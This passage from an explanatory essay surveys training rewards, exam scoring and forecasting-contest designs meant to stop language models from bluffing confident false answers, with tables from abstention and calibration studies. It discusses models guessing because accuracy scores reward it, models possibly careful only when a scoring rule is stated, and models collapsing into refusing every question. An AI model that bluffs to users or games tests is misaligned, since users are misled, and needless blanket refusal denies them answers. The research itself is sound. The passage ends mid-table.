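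The data can't show how strong the second effect is. The seven rows in the table for late 2026 aren't independent observations, because they come from three companies, and models from one company share much of their data and training. Without Google's models, the remaining rates are all between 50% and 59%, too close together to show a relationship with anything. Google's models may guess less for reasons unrelated to how Google treats accuracy scores.

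Accuracy and guessing would also be somewhat correlated even if developers ignored leaderboards, because guessing raises accuracy a little. Longer reasoning could raise both by helping a model recall more facts and making it more likely to commit to an answer.

Comparing successive releases from one company removes some of these differences, but each release still changes many things at once. The public also sees only the versions that a company kept, while the selection claim is about the ones it rejected. A developer could test the claim by running every candidate version on the same questions twice, first allowing it to abstain and then requiring it to answer everything. The run with abstention would show how often each version guesses, and the run without it would show how much each version can answer. If accuracy scores drive selection toward guessing, the versions that the developer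 kept should guess more than rejected versions that could answer just as much. That gap should also have narrowed after January 2026 at companies that follow the index, and by more on factual questions than on tasks where wrong answers still carry no penalty.

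## Training rewards that make admitting ignorance pay

Under a right-or-wrong reward, models stop abstaining because "I don't know" never earns more than a wrong answer. A developer can change the reward without waiting for leaderboards to change. Researchers have tried deducting points for errors, telling the model how sure it must be before it answers, and rewarding it for stating its confidence honestly. These rewards can reduce false answers, but a badly chosen one can teach a model to abstain from every question.

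### Deducting points for errors

The simplest change is a three-way reward that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-L$ for a wrong answer. This makes the error penalty and the answering threshold it implies part of training.

In the earlier GRPO example, two of the eight responses were right, four were wrong and two were abstentions. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83.

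| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +1.51 | +3.02 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.90 | −3.62 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.60 |

The penalty raises each abstention's advantage from −0.58 under the 0/1 reward to +0.30, so the update makes abstaining more likely. The penalty matters even more on questions the model never gets right. If six responses are wrong and two are abstentions, a 0/1 reward has no effect, but with the penalty each abstention gets +1.73. If six are right and two are abstentions, each abstention gets −1.73 under either reward, so training still discourages abstaining on questions the model usually gets right.

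Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained two models this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For comparison, they also trained each model with a reward of −1 for both errors and abstentions, which gives the same incentive as 0/1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it had retrieved documents to read:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
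| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward halved the errors and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The two trained models differed only in the reward for abstaining, so this is good evidence that the reward itself matters. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method got right, the model with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the other was wrong on nearly all of them.

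A developer can also adjust the reward for abstaining. If a right answer gets 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As the reward increased, abstention rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, and errors fell from 27% to 19% to 16%.

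Smaller models can react much more sharply. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the same reward on multiple-choice medical questions. Before training, when the models had to answer, Granite 2B got 46.8% right and Qwen3 4B got 67.5%.

| Model | Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
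| Granite 2B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite 2B | 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite 2B | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Granite's jump is too large to be noise. Granite's low starting accuracy probably explains the jump. A model whose accuracy is below the threshold earns more by abstaining from everything than by answering everything. Granite's 46.8% is below 50%, while Qwen's 67.5% is above every threshold in the table.

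A three-way reward can also have no effect, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows. Granite abstained on just 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before training. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite never abstained and got 66% of the problems right. Jha and colleagues then tried first training it on example answers, a random 30% of which were "I don't know". It abstained on 39% of the problems, but only 57% of the answers it did give were right, compared with 66% without this step.

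In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty instead and trained a separate model for each value. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. It also gives the score per 100 problems that each model would earn under different penalties, calculated from its rates.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score, $L=0$ | Score, $L=1$ | Score, $L=10$ |
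|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each model scored best under the penalty it trained with. With a penalty of 1, the model gave up one right answer for every five errors it avoided, which is a good trade. With a penalty of 10, it gave up about three right answers for each error it avoided, which makes sense only if errors are very harmful.

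### Telling the model how sure it must be

A fixed penalty trains a model to use a single confidence threshold for answering, but someone playing a quiz and someone checking a drug dose would want different thresholds. A more flexible design states the threshold $t$ in the prompt and sets the penalty for that question at $t/(1-t)$, so one model could serve both users.

Early attempts didn't work well. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in which the prompt for each question included a random threshold between 0 and 1. The model's abstention and error rates hardly changed with the threshold. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on penalties from 0 to 10, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across their separately trained models.

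*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem to the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and each abstention is 0.75 above the group's average reward. At 90%, the penalty is 9, and each abstention is 6.75 above the average. That difference should teach the model to be more careful at 90%. But the standard deviation is also nine times larger, so after the division the advantage of abstaining is +1.73 in both cases.

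The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. This may not explain the weak response Mohamadi and colleagues saw, because at least their logic-puzzle experiments used a variant of GRPO without the division.

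Removing the division creates a new problem. The penalty is 99 at a threshold of 99%, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the training. He and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward by $(1-t)^b$. With this factor, the expected reward for answering is

$$(1-t)^b\left(p-\frac{t}{1-t}(1-p)\right) = (1-t)^{b-1}(p-t).$$

This is positive exactly when $p > t$, so the factor shrinks the large penalties without moving the threshold. The researchers raised $b$ from 0 to 1 over the course of training. With $b$ fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish thresholds, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With $b$ fixed at 1, it behaved almost the same at every threshold.

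With the gradual increase, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and on 49% at a threshold of 90%, averaged over eight tests. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model did adjust to the prompt, but its accuracy was still below the 90% the prompt specified.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results with Qwen3-14B. A right answer earned $1-t$ and a wrong one lost $t$, which is He and colleagues' reward with $b$ fixed at 1. Terven and colleagues compared this training with a selector, a second copy of the model trained to estimate whether a proposed answer is right. The selector withholds the answer if its estimate is below the threshold $t$. The scores below are averages per question at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

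| Method | Trivia questions answered | Wrong among those answers | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version of the reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Filter using the original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
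| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector did best on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On NQ-Open, which it hadn't trained on, no method did as well as always abstaining. When the threshold in the prompt was raised from 65% to 85%, the share of trivia questions that the reinforcement-learning model answered fell by only 2 percentage points. The drop was just as large in a control version whose reward ignored the threshold, so the model hadn't learned from the reward to respond to the threshold.

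This fits the finding by He and colleagues that fixing $b$ at 1 fails, though Terven and colleagues also trained on only 504 questions, compared with the 30,000 He and colleagues used. The penalty may still have been useful. In an earlier round of experiments, Terven and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B scored higher with threshold-based rewards than with a 0/1 reward, by 0.17 points per question on TriviaQA and 0.31 on NQ-Open.

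They also found a practical problem with penalties. Their automatic grader compared each answer's wording with a list of accepted answers. In a check of 150 responses, 40 that it had marked wrong were right. The sample wasn't random, so this doesn't give an overall error rate, but penalizing right answers teaches a model to abstain on questions it could answer correctly.

### Rewarding honest confidence

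Instead of making the model choose between answering and abstaining, a developer can have it always answer and state how confident it is. Damani and colleagues call their version of this RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = y-(q-y)^2.$$

The first term pays for a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer's chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

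$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = 2pq-q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

In the last form, any gap between $q$ and $p$ lowers the expected reward, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

A model that guesses a birthday at random loses almost nothing if it states a confidence near zero, but loses about 0.64 points on average if it states 80%. The reward doesn't discourage guessing, but a date labeled "less than 1% confident" isn't a bluff, because the model isn't claiming to know it.

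Damani and colleagues tested the method on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, they compared RLCR with ordinary 0/1 training:

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question | 0/1 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same kind of question | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
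| Six other datasets | 0/1 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After 0/1 training, the model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and halved it on unfamiliar ones, with little effect on accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the 0/1 model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

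RLCR is closely related to threshold scoring. Suppose a system shows an answer only if its stated confidence $q$ is above a threshold $t$, and each answer it shows scores $y-t$. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = yq-\frac{q^2}{2},$$

which is exactly half the RLCR reward, as He and colleagues prove. Training with RLCR is therefore like training for a user whose threshold could be anything. In their comparison, RLCR scored higher than their own method with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 versus 0.153, averaged over tests and thresholds) and lower with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.146 versus 0.188).

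The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Without the part that rewards right answers, a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in practice in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on a similar set of questions with paragraphs removed, and measured accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

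| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier term changes the expected reward for an honest answer from $p^2$ to $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. Below that point, the model does better by responding "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which earns 0, so the doubled term in effect creates a hidden 50% threshold for answering.

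The results on other datasets fit this explanation. The doubled term reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems, where a model trained only for right answers scored between 39% and 53% at each level. It had almost no effect on the original version of the paragraph questions, where that model scored 66%. As with Granite, the term reduced accuracy when the model's typical accuracy was below the threshold.

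Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that keep the incentive to answer correctly but penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. As intended, the trained models mostly tended toward the error that was penalized less.

### When a model stops answering altogether

Granite abstained on every question when abstaining earned 0.3, and one of the logic-puzzle models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained did the same with a penalty of 20. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also stop answering questions it almost always gets right. The reward never favors abstaining on those questions, so a model that abstains on everything is not necessarily responding sensibly to a harsh reward.

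Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers a given question at all. A basic training step changes the model's tendency to answer in proportion to

$$a(1-a)\,[\,p-(1-p)L\,].$$

The part in square brackets is the expected gain from answering. The factor $a(1-a)$, which also appeared in Bottman and Oblomkov's condition for honesty, is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore learns very little from the answers it still gives.

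Now suppose the training set has so many hard questions that answering everything loses points. The hard questions push the model toward abstaining. Because the same parameters control the decision on every question, the model also starts to abstain on the easy ones. The easy questions push it toward answering, but that push almost vanishes once $a$ is close to zero.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behavior. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on this decision contains the same factor $a(1-a)$, so it fades at the same time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so the training curve looks like steady progress.

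They demonstrated this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard factual questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model reliably got right and that weren't used in training. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% right, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

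A collapse isn't always permanent, so stopping training early can make a penalty look worse than it is. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and stayed that way for about 6,000, but it later went back to answering most of the questions it knew. The logic-puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10 recovered sooner. It was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles by around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300, when it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones.

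Che and colleagues chose training questions so that answering everything would lose points, and their model had to decide with its first word whether to answer or refuse, so their result doesn't show that collapse is common in ordinary training. A poor starting score can lead to collapse but doesn't always. In one of the *TruthRL* experiments, Qwen2.5 7B had no documents to read and began with many more wrong answers than right ones (48% versus 31%). After training with a penalty of 1, it still answered a third of the questions and got three-quarters of those right.

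With standard GRPO, a penalty above 1 can fail to produce the intended confidence threshold. Once the model rarely answers, a group of eight responses usually contains at most one answer. That answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever it is right more than half the time, even if the developer chose a penalty that implies a 90% threshold. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem because they used a penalty of 1, for which the correct threshold is 50%.

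Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. The reward resembles RLCR's but gives twice as much for right answers. Under RLCR the expected reward is $p^2$, which is almost flat when $p$ is near zero, so the model gains little from getting slightly better at very hard questions. The extra reward adds $p$ to this, so the model is rewarded for any improvement, even on those questions.

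With this reward, the smaller model's confidence was high enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so they didn't test whether the model would state its confidence accurately in words.

### How many right answers caution costs

The three-way reward can lower accuracy substantially. Wei and colleagues found that, on average across four sets of factual questions, Llama with retrieved documents answered 44.4% correctly after three-way training, compared with 52.2% after right-or-wrong training. For Qwen without documents, the figures were 18.6% and 28.6%. Some of the extra correct answers after right-or-wrong training were lucky guesses, but the models could probably have given others without guessing.

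Rewards that let the developer switch abstention off reduce accuracy much less. RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on the kinds of questions it trained on. When He and colleagues set the abstention threshold to zero, their 30-billion-parameter model got 64.1% right, compared with 64.0% after ordinary training. This weakens the argument that developers avoid training models to admit ignorance because it lowers their scores, since developers could set the threshold to zero for accuracy tests and raise it for users.

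Developers can also recover answers lost to abstention by using several models. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem first to the model trained with the largest penalty, and passed it to the next less cautious model only if the previous one abstained. When the sequence ended with the model trained with a penalty of 1, it got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, using about 1.5 attempts per problem. The model trained without a penalty got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong.

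### Knowing its limits or just refusing

On CRAG, the accuracy of the answers Llama gave rose from 53% before training to 74% after training with the three-way reward, so it was more likely to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. If it had only learned to refuse more often, it would have dropped right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and the accuracy of the remaining answers wouldn't have changed.

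School mathematics was a harder test because the model had trained only on factual questions. After three-way training, Llama abstained on 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before. Wei and colleagues also trained another version to imitate "I don't know" responses to factual questions that the original model had failed in all of 256 attempts. That version abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems, including some it could have solved, and got 2.4% right.

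Selective abstention transferred less well to harder factual questions. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, three-way training raised the accuracy of the answers Llama gave without documents from 14% to 34%, still well below the 50% threshold implied by the penalty.

The results from He and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model show a similar limit. The scores below are averages over ten thresholds $t$ from 0 to 90%. At each threshold, a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and always abstaining earns zero.

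| Test | Ordinary 0/1 training | Training with stated thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −0.169 | +0.091 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +0.026 | +0.112 |
| HotpotQA (combining paragraphs) | +0.222 | +0.258 |
| AA-Omniscience (expert facts) | −0.198 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | −0.309 | −0.132 |

The model improved on every test in the table, but on the two tests of factual recall it would still have scored higher by never answering. On SimpleQA-Verified, the accuracy of its answers was on average 37 percentage points below the stated threshold, almost the same gap as after ordinary training. It lost fewer points mainly because it answered less often, and it does not seem to have learned which answers to withhold on these questions.

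A likely reason is that failed reasoning on a mathematics problem gives a model more signs of error than a wrongly recalled date does. The model trained by He and colleagues also had little practice at judging its own recall, because its training used mathematics and questions that came with paragraphs to read. Training on factual recall might help, but the results of Terven and colleagues suggest that improvement won't be easy. Even their selector, which was trained on trivia, did no better on a second set of factual questions than always abstaining would have.

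## Tests and rankings that discourage bluffing

A developer can change its own training rewards, but it shares tests and leaderboards with its rivals, so changing their scoring would change the incentive for every developer at once. Exam boards have penalized wrong answers for decades, so there is good evidence on how people respond, and some of it is discouraging.

### Penalties for wrong answers in exams

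The usual penalty, known as correction for guessing or formula scoring, makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. On a question with $k$ options, a blind guess is right with probability $1/k$, so the penalty $L$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{k}-\frac{k-1}{k}L=0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad L=\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

The SAT, an American college admission test, had five options per question and took off a quarter of a point for each error. Under this rule, answering raised a student's expected score only if the chance of being right was above 20%, which is $1/k$ for $k = 5$ options. A student who could rule out one option therefore gained a sixteenth of a point on average by guessing among the other four.

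So the correction removes the reward for blind guessing without rewarding blank answers. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, show that a rational student who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a question blank. Yet the instructions on such exams typically discourage guessing, and a student who follows them can score lower than one who doesn't. Budescu and Bar-Hillel endorse binary marking, partly because scores then depend less on students' motives and on how well they judge their own uncertainty.

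Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, tested how a penalty for wrong answers affects guessing, using 20 history questions from SAT practice tests. Without a penalty, all but one person answered every question. When a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, people skipped 2.9 questions on average, or 1.6 if they knew that the questions came from the SAT. Even a random guess gained a sixteenth of a point on average, so every skipped question lowered the expected score. Someone who was 50% sure of an answer and skipped it gave up an expected 0.375 points.

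Baldiga also had everyone answer the same questions without the option to skip, and say how sure they were. Men and women did about equally well and were about equally confident, but when wrong answers were penalized, women had skipped 2.8 questions on average and men 1.6. Women also accepted fewer risky bets, which explains less than half of the gap in skipping, according to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014). People who skipped questions scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge.

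Evidence from real exams is more mixed. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that the gender gap in skipped questions shrank after Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its college entrance exam. Giving credit for blanks can have a similar effect to penalizing errors. Iriberri and Rey Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 mathematics tests that gave a point for a blank on half of the questions, and girls left significantly more of those questions blank than boys did.

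But in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Perrone and Funk (2016) randomly assigned penalties to questions in a microeconomics exam at a Spanish university and found no harm to women. Women did better than men on both parts of the exam, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. In *Concepts and Calculations*, Gioia (2024) found that under a penalty women skipped more calculations than men but answered more questions about concepts. There is strong evidence that penalties make some people omit answers they should give, but which people are disadvantaged varies from exam to exam.

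Tests can also give credit for partial knowledge. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong instead of picking a single answer. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that, compared with a penalty for errors, elimination testing reduced the share of students who left anything blank by 28% on average but didn't raise average grades.

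### Which exam problems carry over to models

An exam is supposed to measure knowledge, so it is flawed if boldness changes a student's score. Users of a language model also need to know how willing it is to answer, because a model that answers only when it is fairly sure is a different product from one that always answers, even if both have the same knowledge. A single score that penalizes wrong answers still mixes knowledge with willingness to answer, so test results should also include the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions.

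Baldiga's test-takers skipped questions that were worth answering, but current models tend to make the opposite mistake and answer many questions they should skip. A penalty for wrong answers that hurts cautious students may therefore do little more than reveal overconfidence in models. This could change if developers trained models to abstain too readily, as some experiments with training rewards did.

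The exam formula itself would be a poor choice for AI tests. Suppose a model has narrowed four options down to two equally likely ones. With the standard penalty of a third of a point, guessing between them gains it $0.5 - 0.5/3 \approx 0.33$ points on average. On open-ended questions, the formula gives almost no penalty. A wrong birthday, for example, would lose the model 1/364 of a point, because there are 365 possible dates. A penalty meant to discourage bluffing has to reflect the harm a false answer does, which doesn't depend on the number of options.

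Budescu and Bar-Hillel thought it very hard to give good advice to students who aren't fully rational or who want something other than the highest expected score, but this worry applies only partly to models. Instructions can state the exact threshold for answering, and a model doesn't get nervous, but it may still misjudge its chances of being right. Wording could matter too. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* used three experiments to examine how the framing of a scoring rule affects how sure people want to be before they answer. In a small test on models, Kalai and colleagues compared a penalty for errors with the equivalent credit for abstaining, and performance seemed similar.

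### Telling the model the rules

An open rubric lists the points for right and wrong answers and includes an instruction for the model. If a wrong answer loses one point, the instruction is to abstain when an answer is less than 50% likely to be correct. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would give developers a reason to adopt a simple consistency check that reduces false answers. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether the answers agreed. If so, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know". The researchers ran the check on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

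| Model | Rules not stated, no penalty | Rules not stated, penalty of 1 | Rules stated, no penalty | Rules stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

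The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. With the check, Gemini's errors fell from 28% of the questions to 9%, while its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. GPT-5's errors fell by about 30 points and its accuracy by 7.

When the models were told the scoring rules, the check raised every model's score, with or without a penalty. Much of this improvement came from the penalty alone, since the check also helped all four models in the second column, where there was a penalty but the models weren't told about it. Stating the rule made the models abstain more, which raised their scores under the penalty even without the check. It also removed the conflict with accuracy.

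The second of these is partly due to the system's design. When the stated penalty was zero, the system never abstained and instead used a different prompt to pick the better of the two answers. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 and its fall from 0.71 to 0.61 therefore come from different procedures. The comparison is still fair for this argument, because a system can switch procedures only if it is given the scoring rule. But it doesn't show that a model can abstain more and also get more answers right.

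Models also didn't follow the rules very well. Kalai and colleagues report that they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. Yet without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. An open rubric gives developers a reason to fix this, but it doesn't improve a model's knowledge of its own limits.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. The right threshold also depends on the subject, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. They suggest that tests could leave the rule out and score errors by context, to see whether models can judge how serious a mistake would be, though harms are hard to quantify. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstained is also crude,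 because it leaves no place for an answer such as "I would guess 1962".

A related risk is that developers train models to be careful only when a question comes with a scoring rule. Such a model would do well on open-rubric tests and still bluff to its users. Testers could check for this by asking some questions without the rule and publishing how many the model gets wrong.

### Why the best forecaster can lose

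Penalties for wrong answers and proper scoring rules discourage bluffing by test-takers who want a high score, but they may not stop a model that is slightly behind from bluffing when only first place counts. In forecasting contests, the pressure to finish first also affects how confident forecasters say they are, even when they aren't behind.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled forecasters who earn a proper score but also want to beat a rival. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate, reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe. As a result, their reports will look overconfident even if their beliefs are well calibrated.

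*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case. One forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely and her rival thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, she has the better score and wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating quadruples her chance of winning but worsens her expected Brier score by only $(0.95-0.8)^2 = 0.0225$.

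In a forecasting competition, honesty can even make winning impossible. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses, even though she reported the true probability.

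More questions would help Alice. If all three made the same forecasts for 100 independent events, Bob could beat her only if more than 70 of the events happened, which has a less than one in 10,000 chance. On a long test, exaggeration therefore helps mainly between rivals who are nearly equal, as those at the top of an AI leaderboard often are.

People do exploit this. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, runs one each year to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explained that he had modeled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize" (quoted by Witkowski and colleagues). A leaderboard that ranked language models by the Brier score of their stated confidence would give developers a similar reason to make models sound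 surer than they should be.

### Picking the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best policy. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but such a contest has only a few possible results, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. They propose drawing the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasts.

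Give each of $n$ forecasters a proper score $S_i$ between 0 and 1. Forecaster $i$ then wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(S_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}S_j\right).$$

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which is then adjusted by the difference between their score and the average of the others' scores. The chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, and their chance of winning rises linearly with their own, so the report with the highest expected score also gives the best chance of winning. Because there is only one prize, this holds whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk.

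The forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival at 90% now has, by her own estimate, a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. She no longer gains by exaggerating, but accurate forecasters have little advantage over inaccurate ones. With 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster facing 99 hopeless ones would win only 2% of the time.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the overall prize to whoever wins the most. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. The contest still rewards honest forecasts as long as forecasters believe the questions are independent, and all the forecasters can be ranked by how many lotteries they win.

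The number of questions needed for this guarantee can be very large, though. Suppose there are 100 forecasters and the organizer wants to be 95% sure of choosing one whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best. Under the formula that Frongillo and colleagues prove, the lottery is guaranteed to achieve this with about 444,000 questions. If everyone were honest anyway, choosing the highest scorer would need about 1,500. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and leading models are often much closer together than the 0.1 margin.

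Frongillo and colleagues also offer a method that needs fewer questions, based on a standard machine learning technique. The organizer still draws the winner at random, but the odds favor high scorers more strongly. The odds also change gradually enough that a small change in one forecast can't decide the contest. Forecasters may still misstate their beliefs slightly, but misstating them by more than a set amount lowers their chance of winning. The number of questions needed grows only as fast as it would with honest forecasters.

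The same lottery could apply to tests with abstentions. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for wrong answers. A model with a 40% chance of being right would average 0.4 by guessing and 0.5 by abstaining, so in a two-model contest a guess lowers its chance of winning that question's draw by 5 percentage points. A model that is behind therefore no longer has a reason to make that guess. The drawback is that the better model would sometimes come second on the leaderboard by chance, which would be hard to explain to the public.

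### Changing what a rank is worth

Another option is to keep the ranking and change the prizes. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, extend Seel and Strack's casino model to contests that reward more than one rank. Suppose again that ten players start with 100 chips each and can take fair gambles. The formulas from Nutz and Zhang's paper give these results:

| Prizes | Highest possible finish | Median finish |
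|---|---|---|
| First place only | 1,000 chips | 2 |
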